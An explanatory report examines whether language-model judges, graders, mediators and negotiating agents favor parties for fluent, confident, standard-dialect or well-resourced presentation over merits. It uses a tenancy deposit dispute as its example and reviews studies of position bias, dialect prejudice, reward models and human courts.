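# Do AI intermediaries favor the more articulate, fluent or well-resourced party?

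## What it would mean for an AI intermediary to favor a party

Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, are increasingly used as intermediaries between people whose interests conflict. They help decide claims, grade competing work, mediate disputes and negotiate on someone's behalf. The parties rarely write equally well or have equal resources, so it matters whether the models favor the party who presents a case better when the case itself is no stronger.

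For example, a tenant moves out after three years, and the landlord wants to keep £400 of the deposit for a stained carpet. Both sides agree that the carpet was new when the tenancy began, that it now has two stains, and that cleaning did not remove them. They disagree only about how much of the carpet's lost value is fair wear and tear. The landlord's agent sends a fluent, well-ordered page, and the tenant addresses the same points from the other side in a few halting sentences.

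nidirect's *Sorting out disputes*, an official guide for Northern Ireland, describes what happens next: the deposit scheme asks both sides for evidence, and an independent adjudicator decides how much of the money goes back. One British provider, the Tenancy Deposit Scheme, handles tens of thousands of these disputes a year, according to Bastin (2025). Some of that work could pass to machines. The head of civil justice in England and Wales, Vos (2025), in *Innovations in the Housing Sector*, was sure that many property disputes would suit machine decision-making, but left open whether society would want a machine to decide who may stay in their home.

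The *merits* of the deposit case are the facts, evidence and rules that should decide it. Its *presentation* is how each party puts it: the variety of English, fluency, confidence, order, length and rhetoric. Justine Tomlinson, an executive at an inventory company, insists in the trade outlet Property Industry Eye that adjudicators go by evidence and not by persuasive wording. That is the right standard, and researchers can test whether an AI adjudicator meets it.

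An *intermediary* is a system that stands between parties to judge, rank, summarize, mediate or negotiate. The most familiar role is the judge. The American Arbitration Association's AAA-ICDR (2025) offers an AI arbitrator for two-party construction cases that rest on documents alone. Each party checks the system's account of its submission, and a human arbitrator revises and authorizes the award. A grader scores work without hearing a dispute, for example when a model reviews papers whose authors compete for places at a conference.

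A mediator gives no verdict, but it could still favor a party by proposing terms closer to that party's demand. In *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes* (Hale and Gratch, 2026), people worked through a dispute with an AI mediator, a human mediator or no mediator, and the mediators acted only through messages, such as suggestions for a trade-off. A negotiating agent bargains for one side, and it would show favor by conceding more to a more articulate counterpart. When a model oversees other AI systems, those systems are the parties, and the more articulate one may be wrong.

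### A definition by comparison

A high win rate does not show that an intermediary favors anyone. Landlords might win most deposit disputes before a perfectly neutral adjudicator because they keep better records. What counts is how a party's chances change when the presentation changes and the merits do not:

favoring = P(win | merits, presentation A) − P(win | merits, presentation B)

Each term is the probability that the party wins, given the merits and one way of presenting them. An intermediary can favor a party without intending to.

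Suppose an evaluator submits the deposit file to a model 2,000 times (the figures are invented). Half the runs include the tenant's own halting statement, and half include a fluent rewrite that adds no fact or argument. The landlord's page stays the same. The model awards the £400 to the tenant in 480 of the 1,000 runs with the halting statement and 600 of the 1,000 with the fluent one. Favoring is 0.60 − 0.48 = 0.12, so the fluent rewrite raised the tenant's chance of getting the money by 12 percentage points.

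The number of runs matters because language models answer with some randomness. With 100 runs of each version, the margin of error would be about fourteen points either way, so the same gap could be chance. With 1,000 runs, it is about four points. Even then, the result applies to only one file, so researchers test hundreds of cases.

Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, account for randomness in the verdicts by also sending each original prompt a second time. They calculate the *excess*, which is the share of verdicts that change after an irrelevant alteration minus the share that change on repetition. If rewording changes 15 verdicts in 100 and repetition changes 4, the excess is 11 percentage points.

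Flipped decisions can also cancel out. In *Style over Substance?*, Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) had six models review 504 conference papers, each in native-like and non-native-like wording. Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 11.1% of the papers above the acceptance line only in the native-like version and 10.9% only in the other. Neither style gained on balance, but the decision differed for more than a fifth of the papers. This model's scores also varied a good deal when it reviewed the same text again, so the result looks more like unreliability than favoring, though an author whose paper fell below the line would lose just as much either way.

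Other researchers measure favoritism with scores instead of wins. *Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026) defines a judge as unbiased if E[s(T(x))] = E[s(x)], meaning that a rewrite T that keeps the facts and logic of a text x does not change its expected score s. A judge that scored at random would also meet this condition, so Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Style Wins, Substance Loses*, measure style bias and also check whether the judge scores a research idea with stronger substance above a weaker version. Without help, their judge models scored the stronger version higher in only about half of the pairs.

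### Five advantages that often come together

The words "articulate", "fluent" and "well-resourced" cover several things. *Language variety* is the kind of English a party writes, such as a regional dialect or the English of a second-language speaker. *Fluency* is how smooth and clear the writing is. The two are separate, since many people write fluently in a dialect and many native speakers of standard English write unclearly.

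Writers often convey *confidence* with a few small words. Linguists call expressions such as "may" and "appears to" *hedges*, and expressions such as "clearly" *boosters*. A tenant can write that the wear "seems normal" or "is clearly normal" on the same evidence.

*Persuasive skill* is the choice and arrangement of arguments. In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, Suttle and Lillis (2026) had models argue and decide difficult appeal cases. They point out that one advocate can beat another by raising a point the other missed or by making the same point more convincingly. Only the second is purely a matter of presentation, though argument quality and merit are hard to separate in practice.

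*Money and access to better tools* work indirectly, through what each party submits. Money buys polish and skilled argument, but also evidence, such as a professional inspection, that is relevant to the merits. AI now provides some of the polish for little money. Vos observed that litigants use it to turn rambling complaints into orderly claims. *Tenant Uses AI to Beat Down His Landlord in Court* (Wilkins, 2026) describes a London tenant who challenged a rent rise with paperwork drafted by AI and won a cut of about $279 a month. The tenant had also looked up the rents of similar flats, so the case doesn't show that the tribunal rewarded good prose.

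These advantages affect a text in different ways, and a model can respond to one and not another. In the experiment by Macharla Vasu and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the confident version of a paper higher in 40% of cases and the hedged version higher in 6%. It scored the version with native-like wording higher in 19% of cases and the version with non-native-like wording higher in 21%.

Models also differ in how layout and length affect their verdicts. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) gave five models pairs of answers that deserved a tie. The bias score, which runs from −1 to 1, was the share of verdicts for one type of answer minus the share for the other. Four of the models strongly preferred an answer with formatting marks to the same content in plain prose (0.40 to 0.76), while GPT-4o did so only slightly (0.10). On length, Llama 3.3 leaned towards longer answers (0.44)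 and Claude Sonnet 4 towards shorter ones (−0.12). Calling a model "biased" is therefore not very informative without naming the feature and the direction.

### How a language model becomes a judge

Developers first train a language model on an enormous body of writing, adjusting it to assign a higher probability to the word that actually comes next. Some kinds of writing are much more common in that body than others, and the model predicts the common kinds better. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) cites earlier work suggesting that models acting as judges may favor text that is easy for them to predict, and that they give lower scores to answers in languages with little training data.

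Prediction alone does not make a useful assistant, so developers go on to collect human preferences. People read two answers to the same request and pick the better one. Developers then train a *reward model*, typically a language model that returns a single score instead of text, to score the picked answers higher. A common formula links the scores r₁ and r₂ to the choices people make:

P(people prefer answer 1) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂))

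If two answers have equal scores, the reward model predicts that a person is equally likely to choose either one. If one answer scores a point higher, the predicted chance that a person chooses it is about 73%. The developers then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Each comparison records which answer a person chose but not why. If raters tended to pick confident-sounding answers, the reward model would score such answers higher whether or not they were right. This seems to have happened already with length, since Lukassen and colleagues cite evidence that reward models favor longer responses.

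A set of instructions is enough to turn the finished model into a *judge model*. *Exploring Biases in GPT-4o, Claude, and Qwen2.5 Judgements* (Couch, 2025) includes a typical set. The model must act as an impartial judge, compare two answers for qualities such as relevance and accuracy, disregard their order and length, and end with the letter of the better one. For the deposit dispute, the tenancy rules and the agreed facts would replace the question, and the two submissions would replace the answers. Some judge models instead score one text at a time.

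Couch's three judge models picked whichever answer came first about 75% of the time, despite the instruction. This is *position bias*, a tendency to favor the answer or party in a particular place. It can also favor the second answer. In *LLM Judges Are Unreliable*, Padolsey found that eight models chose "Response B" about 61% of the time. With one style of labels, explicitly telling the models to avoid position bias increased their tilt towards the second answer by more than five points.

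The newest general-purpose models have nearly lost their position bias. Lukassen and colleagues swapped the order of two answers and measured an excess of 37 and 21 verdicts in 100 for two older judge models, but at most 6 for five models from 2026. Cheaper systems still have the bias. The same study found it in all eight of the *typed decision models* it tested, which return a probability for each permitted answer without writing any text. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) found that swapping the answers changed between 25% and 76% of judgments among three small language models.

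According to *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), position bias is most pronounced when the two answers are close in quality, as they are in a balanced dispute. If a deposit scheme always put the landlord's submission first, even a modest order effect would consistently help or hurt landlords. Submitting each case in both orders guards against this. Soumik tested a version that keeps a verdict only if it is the same in both orders and otherwise declares a tie. Tests for fluency bias need the same precaution, because an order effect can be mistaken for a preference about prose.

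### What each kind of evidence can establish

| Evidence | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Studies of human judges | Whether people reward presentation, and so whether a model could pick up the habit from their writing and ratings | Whether any given model has done so |
| Matched-text tests: same content, two wordings | Whether wording causes a change in the judgment | Whether the rewrite kept the merits intact, and how far real parties differ in wording |
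| Trials with unequal advocates | How far the verdict depends on who argues a side | Whether the stronger advocate won on style or on better reasons |
| Debates with a known answer | Whether persuasion moves the judge away from the truth | What happens where experts disagree about the answer |
| Disputes in which one party is the model's user | Whether the model sides with the person it is talking to | How a neutral intermediary would treat the same parties |
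| Negotiations between unequal AI agents | How much the party with the weaker agent loses | Which outcome the merits called for |
| Mediation and arbitration with real people | What happens to parties in practice | How much of the outcome the merits explain |

A matched-text test depends on the quality of its rewrites. Macharla Vasu and colleagues used one model to write all of theirs, under rules that fixed the content, length and structure, and then ran automated checks against the originals. On a measure of factual consistency with a maximum of 1, the confident versions scored 0.965 and the hedged ones 0.895. Removing hedges and boosters raised the hedged versions' score to 0.935, so those expressions account for only part of the shortfall. An automated score can't settle whether a hedge changes only the tone or also the claim, because that is partly a matter of judgment.

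Trials with advocates do not need identical content. Suttle and Lillis randomly assigned advocate models to sides, so that each would win about half of its contests if only the merits counted. Any departure from half measures the judge's *persuadability*, or how far the verdict depends on which advocate argued a side. A result close to half is harder to interpret, because the judge may have formed its own view of the law and kept to it, or may have picked a winner more or less at random because it couldn't tell a good argument from a bad one. To separate these possibilities, Suttle and Lillis ran further trials with a single advocate and with the order of the parties reversed. They found signs that at least some of the seemingly steady judges were failing to tell strong arguments from weak ones.

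## Human judges, and why a language model might lean the same way

Lawyers and social scientists studied whether human courts favor the richer or better-spoken party long before anyone proposed an AI adjudicator. Their findings are relevant to language models because the models learn from what people write, and then from which answers people prefer.

### Money and experience in court

The best-known argument that resources shape the outcome of cases is legal scholar Marc Galanter's *Why the "Haves" Come Out Ahead* (1974). It divides parties into *one-shotters*, who rarely go to court, and *repeat players*, who fight similar cases again and again with little at stake in any one of them. For example, a person hurt in a car crash is a one-shotter up against an insurance company that is a repeat player. Most repeat players are larger and richer than their opponents.

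Repeat players gain much of their advantage before a dispute begins. A landlord with many flats writes the contract, requires the deposit and keeps records that later serve as evidence. If a dispute follows, the landlord knows the procedure and can risk losing an occasional case. Large litigants can also settle cases that might set a bad precedent and fight the promising ones, so Galanter expected precedent to favor them.

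These advantages exist even when the judge is unbiased. Galanter assumed for the sake of argument that judges apply the rules equally to both kinds of party. An AI judge that ignored presentation completely would leave the advantages in place, because records and precedents are both part of a case's merits.

Courts can add to them, however. Galanter described American courts as passive and overloaded. They leave each party to gather evidence and present its own case, as if both had the same money and skill, and they have too little time for most cases. Galanter cites observers at a landlord-tenant court in Detroit, who found that when a tenant had no lawyer, judges ordinarily did not question the landlord's claims or tell the tenant what defenses the law allowed. But the judges often asked tenants for rent receipts, and clerks helped landlords fill in their forms.

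The evidence on outcomes is weaker than the argument. Galanter called his essay speculative. In a sample of 7,900 civil cases from three cities, businesses and government bodies won more often as plaintiffs than individuals did. This fits his argument, but such plaintiffs may also choose stronger cases. *A Classic at 25* (1999), a comment on the essay and the research that followed it, concluded that it was still unclear whether the "haves" come out ahead in litigation.

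Comparisons of people with and without lawyers have a similar problem. In research that Galanter cites, people with lawyers recovered money for car injuries more often than people without, and recovered more in comparable cases. Tenants with lawyers did better in eviction cases. But lawyers choose their clients, and those who serve poorer people often accept only clear-cut cases. Assigning lawyers at random would remove this problem, but the comparison would still measure everything a lawyer does, including finding evidence and spotting a defense the client had missed. It could not show how much of the benefit comes from presentation.

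### Speech style and accent

In *The Power of Language*, Conley, O'Barr and Lind (1978) recorded more than 150 hours of criminal trials in Durham County, North Carolina, and listened for patterns in how witnesses spoke. Poor and less educated witnesses were the most likely to use a style the researchers called *powerless*, with many hedges ("I guess"), hesitations ("uh"), polite forms and rising, question-like intonation. Expert witnesses and well-educated, white-collar men tended to use a plainer, *powerful* style. Experiments can vary the style of speech while holding the facts constant.

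The researchers then had actors record one witness's evidence in both styles, with the same facts. The woman's powerless version had 73 hesitations and 22 hedges, while her powerful version had 13 and 2. Ninety-six students each heard one tape and rated the witness from −5 to +5. For truthfulness, the woman averaged 3.70 in the powerful style and 1.88 in the powerless one, and the man averaged 4.24 and 2.86. The style made an even bigger difference to how competent the man seemed (2.44 against 0.18).

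These students rated a witness individually and did not return a verdict. *The Effects of Hedges and Hesitations On Impression Formation* (1987), a later study of a simulated trial, found that hedges and hesitations affected perceptions of guilt as well. The hedges may also have changed the evidence slightly, since "Yes, I guess I do" is a weaker claim than "Yes".

Emphatic words don't always make a speaker sound confident. In the tapes, the woman's powerless version contained 35 intensifiers, such as "very" and "definitely", and her powerful version contained none. Witnesses can overuse these words until their plain statements sound doubtful, so adding "clearly" and "definitely" to a text may not make it sound more assured.

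Style also influenced listeners with legal training. In another experiment, Conley and colleagues compared witnesses who told their story at length with witnesses who gave short answers to frequent questions. Law students rated the female witness's competence at 2.40 when she spoke at length and 0.18 when she gave short answers. Further analysis suggested that listeners were guessing what the lawyer thought of the witness, since a lawyer who lets a witness talk presumably trusts them to do it well.

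The evidence on accent is more mixed. Lev-Ari and Keysar (2010), in *Why don't we believe non-native speakers?*, played 45 trivia statements to 30 native speakers of American English, who marked each one on a 14-centimeter line from "definitely false" to "definitely true". The average mark was at 7.59 cm for native speakers, 6.95 cm for speakers with a mild foreign accent and 6.84 cm for those with a heavy one, a drop of about 5% of the line. The listeners knew that the speakers were only reading out what the experimenter had written, so the speakers' own knowledge was irrelevant. Lev-Ari and Keysar concluded that people mistake the effort of understanding a speaker for doubt about the statement. When they warned a second group about this, the penalty for a mild accent disappeared but the one for a heavy accent remained.

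Several later researchers did not find the effect. Lorenzoni, Faccio and Navarrete (2024), in *Does Foreign-Accented Speech Affect Credibility?*, tested 60 Italians with speakers from 16 countries. People tend to believe a statement more when they hear it again, and a foreign accent should weaken that tendency if people believe speech less when it is harder to follow. The accent did not weaken it, even though another group of listeners rated the foreign speakers less favorably as people.

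Barlow and colleagues (2024), in *Effects of exposure and explicit stereotypes on veracity judgments*, repeated an experiment with Polish-accented English that had originally supported Lev-Ari and Keysar. According to FORRT's *Exposing Individuals to Foreign Accent Increases their Trust*, an entry in an atlas of replications, the accent affected neither comprehension nor belief in the repeat. This does not refute Lev-Ari and Keysar's explanation that listeners mistake difficulty understanding a speaker for doubt about what the speaker says, because the accent did not make the speech harder to understand.

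People do judge job candidates by accent. Spence, Hornsey and colleagues (2024), in *Is Your Accent Right for the Job?*, combined 139 effect sizes and found that people see candidates with standard accents as more hireable. Accent therefore seems to count against a person more reliably than against a single statement, and judges and arbitrators often have to assess both the person and the statement.

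### Language the model has seldom seen

A language model can misunderstand a party even though it doesn't have to strain to hear them. It learns how a phrase is used from examples, so it is more likely to misread one that is rare in its training text. In Irish English, "I'm after cleaning the carpet" means that the speaker has just cleaned it, but a reader who doesn't know the construction could think the speaker plans to clean it. In a dispute over whether a tenant cleaned before leaving, that reader would miss a fact that supports the tenant and might then decide impartially but on the wrong facts. The largest models probably know this phrase, but they are unlikely to know every regional or second-language usage equally well.

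A model could also interpret unfamiliar wording correctly and still give it a lower score, which would be closer to what Lev-Ari and Keysar reported in people. Researchers have tested reward models for this kind of dialect bias. Asking the tenant "Do you mean that you had already cleaned it?" would correct a misreading, but it wouldn't stop a model from scoring unfamiliar prose lower.

### Training on human preferences

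If the people whose choices train a reward model react to answers as the students reacted to witnesses, they will tend to pick the more confidently worded of two equally correct answers.

Suppose they do so 70% of the time (the figures are invented). When two answers are equally assured and only one is correct, they pick the correct one 65% of the time. Under the formula that links scores to choices, the reward for an advantage is the logarithm of the odds that people choose it:

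assurance: ln(0.70 / 0.30) ≈ 0.85

correctness: ln(0.65 / 0.35) ≈ 0.62

If the rewards for correctness and assurance are additive, a hesitant correct answer scores 0.23 points below an assured wrong one, and the reward model predicts that people would choose the correct answer only 44% of the time. The danger is greatest where raters struggle to check the facts, because correctness then adds little to the reward.

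Training a language model on such scores teaches it to write assured answers, but may not teach it to favor assured writing by other people. Macharla Vasu and colleagues found that the model reviewers they tested scored confident versions of papers higher, as we would expect if the training also taught them to favor such writing. But they also cite evidence that writing style and language proficiency influence human peer reviewers, so a model could have picked up the habit from human judgments in its original training text. Comparing the same model's verdicts before and after preference training would help separate the two explanations.

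### Good argument as a sign of a good case

A judge that cannot check a claim may go by how well the party argues it. This is often reasonable, because a good case is easier to argue. Suppose that equally skilled advocates produce a strong brief (a written argument) for 80% of good cases and 40% of weak ones. Out of 100 good cases and 100 weak ones, the judge receives 80 strong briefs for good cases and 40 for weak cases. Two-thirds of the strong briefs therefore support good cases. In general:

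odds after reading = odds before × P(strong brief | good case) / P(strong brief | weak case)

The fraction on the right is called the *likelihood ratio*. Here it is 0.80 / 0.40 = 2, so a strong brief doubles the odds that the case is good, from 1:1 to 2:1.

Now suppose that one party can buy a strong brief 90% of the time, whether its case is good or bad. The ratio is then 0.90 / 0.90 = 1, so the brief carries no information about the merits. A judge that still doubles the odds will estimate a 67% chance that this party has a good case, when the actual chance is 50%.

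The same mistake harms a party who cannot buy a brief. Among equally skilled advocates, the lack of a strong brief suggests a weak case, since it happens in 20% of good cases and 60% of weak ones. But suppose tenants who write for themselves produce a strong brief in only 20% of good cases and 5% of weak ones. They then submit something weaker in 80% of good cases and 95% of weak ones, so a halting statement is only slight evidence of a weak case.

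| Who prepares the brief | Strong brief, good case | Strong brief, weak case | Chance the case is good, given a strong brief | Chance the case is good, given no strong brief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equally skilled advocates | 80% | 40% | 67% | 25% |
| A party who can buy one regardless | 90% | 90% | 50% | 50% |
| Tenants writing for themselves | 20% | 5% | 80% | 46% |

A judge that applied the first row to everyone would give the tenant with a halting statement a 25% chance of having a good case, when the right figure is 46%. It would make this error even if it didn't dislike poor writing.

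A wealthy party's brief can still be informative if the party is selective about what it argues. Galanter cites research on the US Solicitor General, who represents the government in the Supreme Court. At the time, the Solicitor General approved appeals in only a tenth of the government's appealable losses, while its opponents appealed nearly half of theirs. Justices were commonly said to turn to the government's brief when they wanted to find the key issues of a complicated case quickly. They had some reason to, since the office dropped so many of its weaker cases.

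Cheap AI writing tools may push everyone towards the second row, at least in polish. Good prose would then be a much less reliable sign of care, and a human or machine judge that had learned to treat it as one would be misled more often.

A judge that can check the argument itself needs such signs less. If the landlord's agent writes that a tenant must pay the full price of a new carpet, a judge that knows the rules on wear and tear can reject the point however well the agent puts it. Suttle and Lillis cite studies showing that language models have more knowledge of US law than of the law of other English-speaking countries. They reasoned that a model might be easier to persuade where its knowledge is limited. If so, a gap in skill between advocates would matter most on questions where the model has the least knowledge.

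### How open to argument a judge should be

Any remedy for these problems should leave judges open to argument. Suttle and Lillis trace the legal standard to the maxim *audi alteram partem*, or "hear the other side". Lawyers now usually defend it as fairness to the parties, but its classical roots also include the idea that a judge who has heard everyone is more likely to reach the right answer. On either view, a hearing is worth little if no argument a party makes could change the result.

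The decision must still be the judge's own. In many hard cases the law permits more than one defensible answer, and a legal system appoints people whose judgment it trusts to choose between them. A judge who always sides with the best advocate lets whoever can pay for that advocate make the choice. Amaya, a legal theorist whom Suttle and Lillis quote, calls the fault of yielding too easily "floppiness and fleetingness" and the opposite fault "rigidity and stubbornness".

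So even an ideal judge's verdict would sometimes depend on the advocates. If a landlord's agent finds a relevant rule that the tenant missed, the landlord should benefit, but not if the agent only puts a familiar point more gracefully.

A judge that spots a missing argument in the tenant's favor can reduce the imbalance. But Suttle and Lillis say that a fair hearing includes, among other things, a decision based only on material that the parties have had a chance to answer. An AI adjudicator that identifies a defense for the tenant should therefore put it to both sides before relying on it.

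### Where a model could do better than a court

A model could avoid both weaknesses that Galanter saw in courts. It doesn't tire, and it can give a £400 deposit dispute as much attention as a large commercial claim. The Detroit judges rarely questioned landlords or explained defenses to tenants, perhaps partly because they had so many cases to hear. A model could ask both parties for the same kinds of evidence and explain the rules to each at almost no extra cost.

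A model could also restate a halting account in clear, orderly prose, so that both submissions reach the decision-maker in the same style. But if the model gets the tenant's account wrong, the error will be harder to notice in fluent prose than the confusion was in the original. The American Arbitration Association's system guards against this by having each party check the summary of its own submission, which works only if the party reads well enough to spot the error.

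Models can also help weak writers earlier, when they draft their claims, as the London tenant who challenged a rent rise did. If both sides have such help, good prose no longer gives one side an advantage, and the judge has to look harder at the evidence. But help with writing can't make up for missing evidence, such as photographs of the carpet that a tenant didn't take when moving in.

Finally, people can inspect a model's habits more easily than a court's. In Detroit, the court kept a case open for about 45 minutes if the landlord was late, but didn't do the same for late tenants. The staff changed the practice after courtroom observers asked about it. Evaluators can test a model for unequal treatment directly, without relying on an observer to notice it.

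## Tests with dialect and non-native writing

People can say the same thing in two varieties of a language, so dialect is one of the easier features to test. Since 1960, linguists have measured attitudes to language with the *matched-guise* method. Listeners hear recordings in two languages or dialects and rate each speaker for qualities such as intelligence. In the classic version, the same person makes both recordings, but the listeners don't know this. Any difference in the ratings must then come from the variety and what listeners believe about the people who use it.

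Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality*, cite an experiment in which listeners found a Black speaker less trustworthy and more criminal when the speaker gave an alibi in African American English rather than Standard American English. Hofmann and colleagues adapted the method to test whether language models make similar judgments.

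### Matched guises in text

The researchers replaced the recordings with tweets. African American English has its own consistent grammar, and more than 30 million people speak it. One tweet begins "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream", where "be" marks something that happens regularly. The standard version begins "I am so happy".

They put each tweet into an unfinished sentence, such as *A person who says "…" tends to be*, and recorded the probability that the model gave to each possible next word. No sentence mentioned race. The measure compares the two versions:

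association = average of ln [ P(word | African American English) / P(word | Standard American English) ]

Suppose a model gives "lazy" a probability of 0.2% after the African American English version of a tweet and 0.1% after the other version (invented figures). The log ratio for that pair is ln 2, or about 0.69. A positive average across pairs means that the model associates the word with African American English. Comparing probabilities this way can reveal an association that a model has learned not to express when asked directly.

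The words that GPT-4 linked most strongly with African American English were "suspicious", "aggressive", "loud", "rude" and "ignorant". When the researchers asked about African Americans by name, the top words were "passionate", "intelligent", "ambitious", "artistic" and "brilliant", so a test that named the group would have missed the negative associations.

The study tested 12 models, from GPT-2 to a 2023 version of GPT-4. They tended to match speakers of African American English with less prestigious jobs, such as cook or guard, and speakers of Standard American English with jobs such as professor or psychologist. In hypothetical trials where the only evidence was a text by the defendant, the models convicted 68.7% of the time when the text was in African American English and 62.1% when it was in Standard American English. For defendants guilty of first-degree murder, they chose death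 over life imprisonment 27.7% of the time when the text was in African American English and 22.8% when it was in Standard American English.

These percentages combine two sets of tweets. In one, each tweet had a translation with the same meaning. In the other, the tweets in the two varieties were unrelated, which is more realistic because people who speak differently often write about different things. Hofmann and colleagues report consistent results across the two sets, but the combined gaps of 6.6 and 4.9 percentage points come partly from unmatched texts.

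The trials also gave the model no real evidence of a crime, only a stray tweet, so it had little except the style on which to base a verdict. The result shows that dialect can change a verdict, but not how much it would matter when weighed against evidence such as a signed inventory and photographs.

Nor does poor comprehension explain the prejudice. Larger models were better at predicting text in African American English, yet they showed more of it.

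### Do later models still do this?

Some AI models favor writers of Standard American English. In *Analysis Of Linguistic Stereotypes in Single and Multi-Agent Generative AI Architectures*, Ullasci, Rondina and colleagues (2026) gave three newer models 15 pairs of sentences, with one sentence in each pair in African American English and the other in Standard American English, and asked whether each writer was a software engineer or a janitor. Claude Haiku 4.5 chose janitor for 14 of the 15 African American English sentences and 8 of the Standard American English ones. Llama 3.2 and Phi-4 Mini showed little or no difference between the dialects on this question.

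A model that passes one dialect test can still fail another. When the models had to choose adjectives from a short list, Claude Haiku 4.5 called the writer "lazy" 10 times when the text was in African American English and 3 times when it was in the standard variety. For Phi-4 Mini, the counts were 8 and 3.

The study's sample of fifteen pairs is small, and some pairs differ in more than dialect. For example, "I am exhausted after working all day" is paired with "I be tired as hell after workin all day", which is also cruder. The study is better evidence that the pattern persists than of how large it is.

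Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026), in *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, used the same 2,019 translated tweets as Hofmann and colleagues. Three models rated each tweet from 1 to 5 on 12 qualities. When shown one tweet at a time, all three scored the standard version higher on good qualities and lower on bad ones. The researchers report the gaps as *Cohen's d*, the average difference divided by the standard deviation of the differences, where 0.5 is a medium effect and 0.8 a large one. Most gaps were small to moderate. The value of d ranged from 0.59 to 0.69 for how articulate the tweet was and was negligible for determination.

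Models also still misread dialect. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) tested six open-weight models, which anyone can download, by having them label tweets as positive, negative or neutral. Replacing the tweets with translations into Standard American English changed the labels for 15% to 53% of them, depending on the model. Another language model wrote the translations, so some labels may have changed because the meaning did. But a mediator that mistook a tenant's neutral remark for an angry one would start the conversation with a false impression of the tenant.

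These three studies used small or older models. Whether the strongest current models share the prejudice against African American English remains open.

### Reward models and dialect

An error in a reward model's scores can spread to every language model that learns from them. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) tested 17 reward models on 1,843 examples, each with a request, a better answer and a worse one. They converted all three texts into African American Language, their term for African American English, using grammar and spelling rules that speakers of the variety had checked.

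A reward model is accurate on an example if it gives the better answer the higher score. The 17 models averaged about 78% accuracy on the original texts and about 74% on the converted texts. All of them did worse on the converted texts, and the drop was statistically significant for 12. For example, when the request was "What is my partner's iPhone PIN?", one model correctly scored a refusal above an answer that gave out a PIN. When the request was converted to "What my partner iPhone PIN?", the same model scored the answer with the PIN higher.

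The four-point loss is modest. It means 26 mistakes in every 100 comparisons instead of 22, and a mistake can favor either answer. Training a language model on these scores would give it somewhat worse guidance about good answers in African American English, but this result alone does not mean the model would disfavor people who use the dialect.

Mire and colleagues also compared the scores for the same answer in mainstream English and African American Language. On converted texts, all 17 reward models scored the mainstream version higher. But on 2,365 pairs of texts by human writers, six models scored the mainstream version higher, nine scored the African American Language version higher, and two showed no clear difference. Those texts were mostly tweets with no request attached, which is unusual material for a reward model. Still, the models may have scored mainstream English higher in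 the first test partly because the conversions sounded unnatural.

The reward models also scored replies in mainstream English higher than replies in African American Language when the request was in African American Language. Training a mediator on such scores would encourage it to answer in mainstream English, whatever variety a party used. If it also drafted a statement for that party, it might replace their words with ones they would not have chosen.

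Hofmann and colleagues had already tested whether preference training creates the prejudice. They compared GPT-3, which had no such training, with its successor GPT-3.5, which had it. GPT-3.5's explicit statements about African Americans were much more favorable, but its hidden associations with dialect were not clearly different. This is only one pair of models, but it suggests that the prejudice comes from the original training text and that preference training does not remove it.

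### Grading when style should not count

Graded schoolwork is closer to a real dispute than a tweet is, because an answer can be right or wrong however the student phrases it. Jadhav, Danve and Shaw (2026), in *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models*, wrote good answers to 60 questions, 20 each in mathematics, programming and essay writing. They then rewrote each answer three times, for a total of 180 rewritten answers: with grammar errors, in informal language and with non-native phrasing. Two open models, Llama 3.3 and Qwen 2.5, graded every version from 1 to 10.

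The instructions were explicit. One line read "Do NOT penalize for grammar, spelling, punctuation, or writing style", and another made the same point about informal and non-standard English. The essays lost marks anyway:

| Rewrite of the essay | Points lost, Llama 3.3 | Points lost, Qwen 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Informal language | 1.90 | 1.20 |
| Non-native phrasing | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| Grammar errors | 0.60 | 0.30 |

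In mathematics and programming, the only statistically significant penalty was 0.40 points, from Qwen 2.5 for non-native phrasing in mathematics. Both models gave most mathematics answers nearly full marks, whatever the wording. A model can check an answer such as x = 4 without relying on the prose around it. The models seem to have used style as a sign of quality when grading essays, which have no such answer to check.

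The lower scores may have been justified. Teachers normally count clear expression as part of an essay's quality, and even a grader who looks only at the argument may find it weaker in slang if the slang version leaves a step implicit. Jadhav and colleagues had human scores for each question but not for each rewritten version, so we can't tell how much of the 1.90 points reflects a weaker argument. This objection applies less to non-native phrasing, since a misplaced article rarely obscures the argument.

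The penalty is not universal. Macharla Vasu and colleagues found that native-like style had only subtle effects on the scores of conference papers. But deciding what counts as fair wear and tear is closer to grading an essay than to checking a sum. If the pattern carries over, dialect and non-native phrasing would have little effect on how much rent a tenant is found to owe, and more on whether a stain is judged excessive.

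Every prompt in this experiment included an instruction to ignore style. The study therefore shows that the instruction did not remove the penalty, but not whether it reduced the penalty.

Kondapally and colleagues found that asking models for fair ratings across dialects reduced the bias in most cases, but the results depended on the exact wording and varied from run to run. Ullasci and colleagues told models to check, step by step, whether a judgment rested on what the person said or how they said it. This worked well for Claude Haiku 4.5. Having one model criticize the answer and another revise it helped all three models they tested, although a separate language model did the scoring.

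*LLMs Silently Correct African American English* describes a way to change a model's output without instructions. The researchers found a direction in the model's internal activity that separated the two varieties, then pushed the activity along it while the model ran. This was about twice as effective as the best alternative at moving the model towards continuing a text in that text's own dialect. But the method requires access to the model's internals, and the researchers measured how the models continued texts, not how they judged people.

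### Real exam answers

Researchers can also use essays that students wrote themselves, which avoids artificial rewrites but makes it harder to hold quality constant. In *Investigating first-language bias in LLM-based automated essay scoring*, Gayed (2026) used a version of the open model Gemma 3 to score 12,100 essays from TOEFL, an English test for university applicants. The writers had 11 different first languages, and human raters had put each essay in a low, medium or high band.

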